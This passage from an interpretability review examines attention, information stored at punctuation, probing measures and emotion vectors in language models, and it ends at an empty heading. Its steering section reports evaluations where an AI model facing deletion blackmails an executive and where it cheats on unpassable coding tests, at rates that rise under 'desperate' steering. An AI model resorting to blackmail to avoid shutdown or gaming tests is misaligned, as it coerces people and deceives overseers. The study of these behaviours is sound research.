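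The commas mattered about as much as all the words before them. Tigges and colleagues then inserted irrelevant text after each preference and compared the effect of the full stops with that of the phrases they ended. The ratio of the full stops' effect to the phrases' effect rose from 0.29 with no extra text to 1.15 with 22 extra tokens.

To test real text, the researchers used film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop. The logit difference fell by 71% when the direction was removed at every token but by only 18% when it was removed at commas, so the size of the bottleneck depends on the measure.

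In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar role for the labels in prompts that contain worked examples. They suggested that, in a prompt with film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", lower layers gather information about each review at its label, and upper layers read it from there. They tested the first step in GPT2-XL and GPT-J by blocking attention from the label words to all preceding text. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking it from random other words instead, had little effect.

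Their evidence for the second step is weaker. In upper layers, the attention weights on the label words predicted which label the model would choose, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.8 (chance is 0.5). But a head that only copied the label it attended to would produce the same correlation, even if the label's vector contained no summary of the example. A compression experiment adds some support. When the researchers replaced the full examples with just the stored vectors of the label words and formatting, the model ran 1.8 times faster with a small loss of performance.

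Newer tests on punctuation give mixed results. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and common function words from the input lowered accuracy, especially on BABILong-4k, a test of finding facts in a long text. In one version, GPT-4o deleted only the tokens it classified as safe to remove. The drop is consistent with such tokens storing context, but deleting them also makes the text less natural and changes its grammar.

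*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the vectors of chosen tokens to zero at one layer. In GPT-2, at layer 4 and in the last five layers, the model failed when only the question mark was zeroed and performed well when only the question mark was kept. Performance at layer 4 also fell when only the full stops were zeroed, even though the question mark was intact. The paper suggests that the many other intact tokens diluted the question mark. The same tests found much less dependence on punctuation in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. Storage at punctuation therefore depends on the model, and a researcher has to test for it in each one before interpreting attention to a comma as retrieval of a clause.

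### How long earlier positions stay useful

To test when information stored at intermediate tokens is ready, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, altered the vectors at all earlier positions from a chosen layer upwards, while the current position continued as normal. They used three 32-layer models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, for questions about capital cities, questions about a paragraph, and news summaries. For simple sums, they used Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics.

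The mildest test froze the earlier positions' vectors at a chosen layer, so the layers above kept reading those same vectors. On prompts about capital cities, freezing the vectors halfway up left accuracy almost unchanged. A second test replaced them with random vectors of the same length, which was harmless only in about the top 30% of layers. A third test replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. In lower layers this changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but in the top third the model still answered "Rome".

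Freezing the vectors at earlier positions, unlike replacing them with random ones, preserves everything the lower layers gathered. If the model still succeeds with frozen vectors, the earlier positions have finished preparing their information, though heads at the current position may still be reading it. The lookback experiments fit this order, since the drink tokens held their addresses well before the final position retrieved the answer.

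The pattern has exceptions. On questions about a paragraph, Mistral matched its normal accuracy only when the freeze began after layer 30. On sums, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance in every case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that sums need attention throughout the layers because every token is critical to the answer.

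*First Attentions Last* (2025) later reported that attention's importance was even more concentrated in the lowest layers. Removing the first attention block of LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.37, compared with 25.12 for later blocks. In Llama2-7B, removing the first block had up to 7.9 times the impact of removing later ones. These tests removed one block at a time, so the remaining attention layers could compensate, and the results do not show that the model would work without any attention in its upper layers.

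### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A comma's vector might contain a summary because training shaped the model to prepare it for later positions, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Alternatively, the information might already help predict the word after the comma, and later heads merely reuse it, which they call breadcrumbs.

To separate them, they trained "myopic" models. Training normally adjusts the computation at each position to reduce errors at later positions as well as its own. Myopic training blocks the signal from later errors. Heads can still read earlier vectors, but training doesn't reward an earlier position for computing something that only later positions need.

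An artificial task showed that transformers can learn to pre-cache. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ of 0 or 1, and the model must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ is useful only at the ten positions after $n$, yet probing showed that the ordinary two-layer model computed it at position $n$. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's scaled error was 0.003. The myopic model's was 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always predicting zero.

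In natural language the difference was small. The table gives the prediction loss of models with the GPT-2 architecture.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the improvement that earlier positions provide, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. But the texts were only 64 tokens long, and the sentiment experiments suggest that summaries matter more over longer distances. Wu and colleagues also found that myopic training hurt performance more in larger Pythia models, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. They started those runs from models already trained in the ordinary way, so the results are not directly comparable with GPT-2's.

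Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training raised the loss much more in tiny models trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29, again on passages of 64 tokens. The methods may account for part of the difference. Wu and colleagues let later errors train the matrices that turn earlier vectors into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the error signal after those matrices, which also stops heads from learning what to read.

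Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it is not. In a toy task that requires induction, the first half of each text is random, so recording the previous token there has no immediate benefit. Myopic models could not learn this task. In ordinary text, the previous token usually helps predict the next one, so training can favor recording it even without pre-caching.

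In the models trained on stories, probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well after either kind of training. Pre-caching had more influence on a feature for how far into the story a passage came. For Gemma 2 2B, a model too large to retrain, the researchers removed individual features and compared the effects on immediate and later predictions:

$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}$$

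A high $Q$ suggests pre-caching, but only around the model's final state, not over its whole training. Features with very high or very low $Q$ often concerned code or the formal structure of a text.

Features with a high $Q$ were less useful than others for predicting tokens up to five places ahead. Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain why researchers can read upcoming words from a model's vectors. How much a vector reveals about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before the first output carried information mainly about the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but about more distant tokens when the model had to find a path through a graph. The paper measured statistical association, which cannot distinguish information the model prepared for later positions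 from information that was already useful where it appeared.

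## What the strength of a representation shows

Representation strength is how strongly a researcher can read a concept from the residual stream at one position and layer. Researchers can measure it at every token and layer, but on its own it doesn't show where the concept came from or whether the model used it. It does give a clue about retrieval when the concept appears at a token whose own word doesn't suggest it.

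### Four measures

Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position and layer, and let $d$ be a direction of length 1 that stands for a concept. The projection of $x$ onto $d$ is $x \cdot d$. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of $x$, so it also depends on the rest of $x$. If $d$ is (1, 0) and $x$ is (3, 4), the projection is 3 and the cosine similarity is 0.6. If a later layer adds (0, 8) to $x$, the projection is still 3, but the cosine similarity falls to 0.24.

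Probe accuracy is the share of cases in which a trained classifier predicts the right label from the vectors. It describes a whole set of vectors, so it doesn't measure how strongly any one token represents the concept. A vocabulary readout, often called the logit lens, treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final residual stream and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting logits. Researchers can also apply it to the concept's direction to see which words that direction promotes.

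In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used all four measures to study representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

| Measure | What it gave in the emotion study | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | how far a token's vector points along an emotion's direction | every token of a document |
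| Cosine similarity | the same, divided by the vector's length | often the colon after "Assistant", just before the response |
| Probe accuracy | how often a classifier picked the right one of 15 emotions | tokens in one speaker's turns |
| Vocabulary readout | the words that an emotion's direction promotes most | none, since it uses only the direction |

Unless otherwise noted, the layer is about two-thirds of the way up the model. At this layer, the direction for "desperate" promotes the words "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

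The choice of layer affects what a vocabulary readout shows. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) built the same kind of directions in Gemma 2 27B, Google's 46-layer open model. The readout became legible only around layers 22 to 26, so at earlier layers it could miss an emotion that a projection would find. Hollowell also cites a finding that differences in implementation can reduce the correlation between two studies' results to 0.02 or 0.03.

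### Decoding a concept and using it

Because researchers train a probe, its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned as well as what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

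Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent layers. Probes with a hidden layer predicted parts of speech about as accurately as linear probes but were much less selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second but substantially less selective, so which layer represents parts of speech better depends on the measure used.

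In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued against preferring weaker probes for measuring how much information a vector contains, because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. But a model's vectors can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does. On this view, being able to decode information from a vector is little evidence of what the model has worked out.

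Neither approach tests whether the model relies on the property. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's vectors, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until linear classifiers could no longer read the property. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT relied on it.

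*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a classifier trained to detect a concept often relies on features that merely correlate with it. Removing the directions the classifier uses can then leave part of the concept in place and destroy other information that the model needs.

### Building the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, or 205,200 stories in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through a character's actions, thoughts and circumstances.

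They then ran the model on the stories and recorded the residual stream at each layer, averaged over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171} \sum_{e'} \bar{x}_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. To remove other influences, the researchers also ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half the variation there, and projected them out of every emotion vector.

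The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user reports taking Tylenol, the projection onto "afraid" at the colon before the response rises with the dose, although only the number changes. As in psychological studies of emotion, the vectors' main axis of variation correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and another axis correlates with ratings of arousal, or intensity (0.66).

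This pattern is not evidence of retrieval. In Gemma, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 for pleasantness about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but it was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, before any attention head had moved information between tokens. The correlation for intensity depended more on the layers, rising from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected to find similar structure in simple word embeddings and treat the pattern as a sanity check.

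The token with the highest projection isn't necessarily the one that supplied the emotion, either. At least 52% of Hollowell's vectors peaked at tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Such peaks might reflect summaries like those that Tigges and colleagues found at commas, but Hollowell treats the peaks as a sign of confounds, and projections alone don't show which explanation is right.

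### Emotions that return with a person

The most direct sign of retrieval in the emotion study comes from 16 short scenarios. Each describes person A as feeling one emotion and person B as feeling another, then mentions both people again. At a later word that refers to one of them, such as "her", the projection onto that person's emotion is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while the projection onto the other person's emotion stays low. Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as the model retrieving the emotion associated with the person.

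The architecture supports part of this description. The embedding of "her" is the same whether the friend is calm or terrified, so some heads must have moved something that distinguishes the two cases. The projection doesn't show which heads did this or whether they read from the emotion word, the friend's first mention or punctuation in between. It also doesn't show whether the next word depended on the emotion. Studies of binding have traced the corresponding steps for objects and drinks by patching vectors, but Sofroniew and colleagues did no patching here.

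### The token before the response

The researchers also tested which position best predicts the emotional tone of the model's answer. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good response would express. In one, the user cheerfully plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The model generated 20 tokens for each prompt, and the researchers averaged the emotion projections over those tokens.

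Projections at the colon before the response correlated with these averages at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for projections at the punctuation that ended the user's message. The two sets of projections correlated with each other at only 0.11, so the representation at the colon is not simply a copy of the user's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that it encodes a prepared emotional tone that carries into the response.

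Eight prompts is a small sample, and part of the difference may come from whose turn it is. The projection onto "loving" rose at the colon in every scenario. If the model's responses are generally warmer than users' messages, the colon will resemble the response more closely even if it contains little prompt-specific information. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from the colon, so the vector there should be informative.

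The vector at the colon can depend on the prompt only if attention heads there retrieved information from the user's message. But the correlation doesn't show that later response tokens retrieve the emotion from the colon. They might instead retrieve it from the user's message directly, or depend on the words already generated.

### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in the model that would reveal a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not it mattered at that moment, just as a person who has had bad news usually stays sad while talking about something else. They used dialogues that opened with a description of how a character felt. They trained a logistic regression classifier to identify which of 15 emotions it was from the vectors in that character's turns, and tested it on a held-out 10% of the data. Random guessing would be right 6.7%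 of the time.

| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The lowest score, for the neutral topics, may be the most informative. In the other four conditions, a model wrote the character's words after receiving instructions about the character's emotion, so the words could contain traces of it. For the neutral topics, the researchers took existing emotion-neutral dialogues and had a model write only the opening description. The character's own words should therefore reveal little about the emotion, yet the probe was right almost six times as often as chance. Something in the opening description evidently affected the vectors in the character's turns, though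 it might have been a detail of the situation rather than the emotion itself.

The probe then failed on ordinary documents. Its activations were very weak, and the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. Holding out 10% of the data would not have revealed this, because the held-out dialogues came from the same prompts and had the same peculiarities.

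A related experiment shows that a probe's label can mislead. The researchers built vectors from dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion and displayed another, labelling each dialogue with the hidden emotion. The resulting "anger" vector was active when people said things like "I am not angry". Adding the "desperation" vector made a fictional man whose marriage was failing deny that he was desperate. The vectors seemed to represent the deflection of an emotion, even though their labels named the emotion the speaker felt.

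### Retrieval on demand or a carried state

Sofroniew and colleagues infer from the failed search that any lasting emotional state is probably either represented nonlinearly or held implicitly in the context's keys and values, where attention can recall it when needed. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the vectors "local". While Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions, and they may return to representing Claude's when the story ends.

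The second possibility is less informative than it seems. Any information that passes from one token to a later one, other than through the text itself, travels through keys and values. A lasting state would therefore have to be stored in them, whether the model retrieved it once, a thousand tokens later, or copied it forward at every token.

The two possibilities also overlap, because an emotion that is linearly readable from a value vector should also be linearly readable from the normalised residual stream that produced it. The failed search covered only the tokens in the character's turns, so the emotion could still have been readable in the opening description, where later heads could retrieve it. The suggestion then reduces to the claim that the model stores the emotion at a few source positions and doesn't maintain it at every position in between.

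Retrieval on demand and a carried state would both use attention. In retrieval on demand, a head at "her" reads directly from the earlier description of the friend, so the tokens in between need not represent the emotion, whereas in a carried state, attention copies the emotion from recent tokens to each new token, and from there to later ones.

The scenarios with two people favour retrieval on demand, because the emotion changes with the person mentioned. A single mood carried through the text would not change like this. However, the model could carry both people's emotions in directions that the emotion vectors do not capture, and express the relevant one when that person is mentioned.

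Other results in the same study suggest a weak state carried across tokens. In one prompt, a user says that things have been "hard" or "good" with their partner, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the projection onto "happy" differed between the two versions throughout the shared text. The difference was largest at "throwing", persisted at a low level through the rest of the description, and became pronounced again at the colon before the response. However, the projections would be the same whether each of these tokens attended to "hard" or "good" separately or the difference passed from one token to the next.

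A representation of an emotion can also persist in a direction that a researcher isn't measuring. Sofroniew and colleagues built two sets of emotion vectors from dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly assigned emotion. One set was for the participant who was speaking, and the other was for the participant who was not. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, so a projection onto the speaker's vectors would mostly miss the other participant's emotion. The second set may partly represent the speaker's reaction to that emotion, since Claude responded with reassurance when the researchers added the vector for the other participant being afraid.

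Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their probes may have missed persistent representations. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent, particularly when the one condition that largely removed clues from the text gave a score well above chance.

Two studies on other subjects show how an experiment could settle more of this. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained models to summarise blocks of their own reasoning, then stopped them from attending to the original blocks. The model computes a summary's keys and values while it can still attend to the full block. In a test with Qwen3-8B on 30 competition maths problems, the researchers kept the text of the summaries but recomputed their keys and values without the blocks. *MEMENTO* reports that keeping the original keys and values is critical, so they can hold useful information that is missing from the summary's text. The equivalent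 experiment for emotion would keep a character's neutral words but recompute their keys and values without the opening description.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested the roles of attention and recurrence separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B-Instruct, which combine attention with recurrent components that pass a fixed-size summary from token to token. When the researchers dropped the recurrent state after the models had read a context, the models could still handle short-range processing but lost the language, persona and tone that the context had set. When the researchers dropped the KV cache instead, the models kept all three but could no longer report the value paired with a specific key.

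A speaker's mood seems closer to tone than to a specific value, which makes it more plausible that a model carries mood forward as a state. But an ordinary transformer has no recurrent state to hold mood, so it must use attention both to track tone or mood and to retrieve specific values.

### What steering showed

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether the emotion vectors affect behaviour. Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. They give the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length. In one test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time.

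| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the increase isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, increasing the "desperate" steering from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. The researchers stress that these effects don't imply that the model feels anything.

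These results show that the vectors can change the model's behavior, which a probe cannot show. But the researchers steered throughout the blackmail evaluation, so they supplied the emotion directly wherever the model might use it. The outcome would be the same whether the model normally retrieves desperation from earlier tokens, carries it forward as a state or computes it from the current words. Steering away from an emotion also differs from removing it, since subtracting a fixed amount of its vector can push the projection well below its usual value.

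An experiment on preferences comes closer to testing attention. The model chose one activity from each of many pairs drawn from a set of 64, and the researchers ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with the projection onto "blissful" at the activity's tokens, and of −0.74 with the projection onto "hostile". The researchers then steered only at the tokens of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

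Here the steering was applied at the activity's tokens, but the model made its choice at the end of the prompt. Only attention heads could have carried the effect between those positions, so the experiment shows that heads transmit some consequence of the emotion vector, though perhaps not the emotion itself. With a strong "blissful" vector, the model described defrauding elderly people as "delightful and heartwarming", so the vector may have changed how the model interpreted the activity before any head retrieved information about it.

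The steering was also strong. In the preference experiment, the researchers added emotion vectors of strength 0.5 at several layers. Across a separate set of test prompts, the average cosine similarity at the colon was between −0.05 and 0.05 for every emotion. Individual tokens can exceed the average, but emotion representations as strong as the added vectors probably seldom occur without steering.

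An appendix gives a clear example of a concept that can be read from layers where changing it has little effect. The correlations between projections and preferences were largely the same across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments could explain the weak effect in upper layers, since attention has often finished moving information from earlier positions to the current one by then. Sofroniew and colleagues conjecture that heads in the middle layers may attend to the preferred option because of the emotion represented there, but they report no test in which they ablated heads, patched them or blocked their attention.

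### Tests of heads in open models

The replications have mostly confirmed the geometry. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations with pleasantness of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Hollowell explicitly leaves out the causal experiments. Hollowell also compared eight recent papers with the original and found that only one used the original method for extracting the vectors and none reproduced the whole procedure.

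An earlier study, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), did test heads. It measured the projection onto an emotion direction $v$ at the last token, just after a layer had added its attention output, then set one head's output to zero and measured again. The change in the projection measures the head's importance, and a large decrease marks the head as one that drives the emotion.

This looks like an intervention on the model, but at this stage it is equivalent to a projection. The layer simply adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, so if $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ writes, removing it changes the projection by exactly

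$$\Delta s = -\,o_h \cdot v$$

Assuming the model doesn't normalise the attention output before adding it, the score identifies heads that write the emotion at the last token, but not the source positions they read from. A head could also score highly by writing the same vector whatever the text says. The study then ablated and strengthened the top heads, which can test their effect on the model's responses. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly uses activation patching to find heads whose outputs align with an emotion direction, in models that process images as well as text.

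*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) measured how much attention Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave to tokens in the user's message while generating a response. Each emotional token received 1.89 times as much attention as a non-emotional one, and the difference was concentrated in layers 10 to 15. Emotion categories could also be read from the model's vectors, but the response did not necessarily express the same emotion as the message. A good response may need to express a different emotion, since a frightened user needs reassurance more than shared fear. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the emotion in the message.

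To show that attention heads retrieve an emotion, a study would need to connect the heads that write it to the tokens they read it from. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) made this kind of connection for objects in boxes by patching the outputs of individual heads. It found one group of heads that passes the position of the correct object from the box's label in the question to the last token, and another group that uses that position there. Sofroniew and colleagues report no comparable circuit for the emotion that returns at "her".

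## What a correlation between attention and representation shows

Researchers who measure both attention and representation can check whether the two rise together. Suppose that a head attends more strongly to the word "terrified" on prompts where the vector at the current position represents fear more strongly. It is tempting to conclude that the head retrieved the fear and that the model used it to choose its answer. The argument has three steps:

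1. Across prompts, the attention weight on a source position rises with the concept's representation strength at the current position.
2. Therefore the head moved the concept from the source position to the current position.
3. Therefore the model used the concept in its answer.

Measurements can establish the correlation, but the correlation doesn't test the assumptions needed to infer that the head moved the concept or that the model used it. The first inference assumes that the transformed value at the source contains the concept and that nothing else would produce the same correlation. The second also assumes that later layers read the concept from the current position and that the answer depends on what they read.

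### Other ways to produce the correlation

Attention and the strength of a representation may be correlated because something in the prompt raises each separately. A frightening story could contain a more vivid emotion word, which attracts more attention from the head under study. The story could also strengthen the representation of fear at the current position through many other heads. The two measurements would then rise together even if the head under study carried no information about fear.

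*Representations in Motion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different pair of measurements. The paper patched up to 30 of a model's most influential attention heads at once. The more heads it patched, the more the model's answer and the rotation of its vectors from layer to layer changed. Patching random heads had almost no effect on either. The experiment does not directly show that the rotation changes the answer, so the paper suggests only that the two share a cause.

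The current position may also represent the concept before the head runs. The head computes its query from the vector at that position, so a stronger representation of the concept can produce a better match with an earlier token's key, and therefore a larger attention weight. In that case, the representation causes the attention rather than resulting from it. For example, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small attends to a previous "love" token because earlier layers already predict "love" as the next token.

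Timkey and Linzen (*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, 2026) consider this possibility for four heads in GPT-2 Small that tend to attend from verbs to their subjects. Given "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed", then compared the probabilities of "blooming", which suits a flower, and "made", which suits a bed. They scored this comparison on a scale where 1 matches the model's preference when the flower is the only noun and 0 matches its preference when the bed is the only noun. Over 46 such sentences, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the correct noun as the subject.

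The four heads were barely more influential than other heads. On this measure, redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of the resampled comparisons, compared with 3.5% on a measure that used all possible next words. The heads may attend to the subject because the model has already identified it, or other components may carry the same information, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

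A head can also attend to a token because of one feature but move a different one. As described earlier, heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to "1945" because of a "correct answer" feature there, but moved the option's letter. If the current position represents "correct answer" for some other reason, attention may correlate with that representation even though the head never moved the concept.

Finally, a correlation may come from combining prompts of different lengths. Suppose two short prompts have attention weights of 0.5 and 0.6 and concept strengths of 5 and 4, while two long prompts have weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and strengths of 2 and 1. Within each length the correlation is −1, but across all four prompts it is +0.84. In short prompts, attention is divided among fewer positions, and the concept may also be stronger because its source is closer. Combining layers can have the same effect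 if both measurements are higher in some layers than in others.

Combining data can hide a relationship as well as create one. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, models this for transformers that read the activity of genes in single cells instead of text. If a relationship between two genes holds in only $n_1$ of $N$ cells, where its strength is $\rho_1$, then its apparent strength over all cells is roughly

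$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1$$

Scoring groups of similar cells separately recovered known relationships up to 1.85 times better than scoring all the cells together.

### Two models with the same correlation

If a head's attention weight on a source position rises in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.5 across five prompts, and the concept's strength at the current position rises in equal steps from 1 to 5, the correlation between them is exactly 1. Two quite different models could produce these numbers.

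In model A, the current position has no component along the concept's direction before the head runs. The source's transformed value has a projection of 10 onto that direction, so the head adds ten times its attention weight along it.

In model B, an earlier layer has already written the concept at the current position, with strengths from 1 to 5. The head's query depends on this strength, so the head attends more to the source when the concept is stronger. But the source's transformed value has a projection of 0 onto the concept's direction, so the head adds nothing to the concept.

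An attention knockout blocks the head from attending to the source. We assume that the freed attention weight goes to positions that also add nothing along the direction.

| Prompt | Attention weight | Concept strength in both models | After knockout in model A | After knockout in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
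| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

More prompts would not help tell the models apart, because the two measurements agree perfectly in both. Projecting the head's contribution onto the concept's direction would distinguish them in this simple case, since the projections are 1 to 5 in model A and 0 in model B. But if the head in model A instead writes a vector with no component in that direction, and the next feed-forward layer turns it into the concept, the projection is 0 in both models and only the knockout distinguishes them. The knockout shows that the head supplied the concept in model A, but not that the model used it.

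### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, published an influential early study that combined such a correlation with interventions. They examined how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Wang and Variengien's team traced the task to 26 attention heads, whose main steps are:

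1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. They include induction heads, whose output here serves as a pointer to the first "John".
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) read from the second "John". Their output changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads at the last token attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary".

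The researchers used path patching to find heads that directly affect the answer. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along the direct path to the logits, leaving the other heads' outputs unchanged. They then worked backwards, patching the paths into the queries, keys and values of the heads they had found.

The name mover heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues plotted each head's attention weight on a name against the projection of the head's output onto that name's logit direction. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81 for both names.

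Two other heads, which the researchers called negative name movers, attended to the names in the same way but wrote in the opposite direction. One of them, the copy-suppressing head, attends to "Mary" most when other components have already promoted it. A researcher who measured the total strength of "Mary" at the last token instead of the head's own output could therefore find that attention rises with the name's strength, even though the head reduces that strength.

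The S-inhibition heads show that the attended token can be misleading about what information a head retrieves. They gave an average weight of 0.51 to the second "John", but carried information about both the name and the position of the first "John". When the researchers altered the name and position separately, position had the larger effect on where the name movers attended. The S-inhibition heads don't attend directly to the first "John", but other heads had already copied its position to the second.

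When the researchers knocked out all the name movers by replacing their outputs with averages, the gap between the logits of the two names fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, compensated. Before the knockout, four of these resembled name movers, while the rest had different attention patterns. The researchers suggest that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. A small effect after a knockout therefore doesn't show that a head was contributing nothing. In model A from the five-prompt example, a backup head could restore the concept and make the model look like model B.

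### Why the correlation is partly arithmetic

A high correlation between a head's attention weight and its output is less informative than it looks, because the output contains the weight as a factor. Suppose only the name's position contributes, with attention weight $a$ and a transformed value whose projection onto the name's direction is $p$. The output along that direction is then $a\,p$. Even if $a$ and $p$ vary independently of each other across prompts, the correlation between $a$ and $a\,p$ is

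$$r = \frac{c_a}{\sqrt{c_a^2 + c_p^2 + c_a^2 c_p^2}}$$

when $p$ is positive on average. Here $c_a$ and $c_p$ are the standard deviations of $a$ and $p$ divided by their means. If the weights vary by 50% around their mean and the projections by 20%, the correlation is 0.91. A spread of 20% is close to what Kobayashi and colleagues found for the lengths of transformed values in BERT.

Any head whose value reliably points towards the attended name will produce a correlation about as high as the one in GPT-2. The informative part of the plot is the slope, which reflects the sign and average size of $p$. Wang and colleagues also tested the heads without using attention weights. They took the vectors at name tokens after the first feed-forward layer, applied each head's value and output matrices, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most. The name was among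 those five in more than 95% of cases for each name mover and in less than 20% for an average head.

The same difficulty affects correlations with the whole residual stream. If researchers measure the concept just after the head's layer, the measurement includes the head's output, which has the attention weight as a factor. Measuring it just before that layer avoids this problem, but the concept may have shaped the query and so the attention weight. In both cases, a correlation can arise even if the model doesn't use what the head moved.

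### A concept that becomes readable when a task needs it

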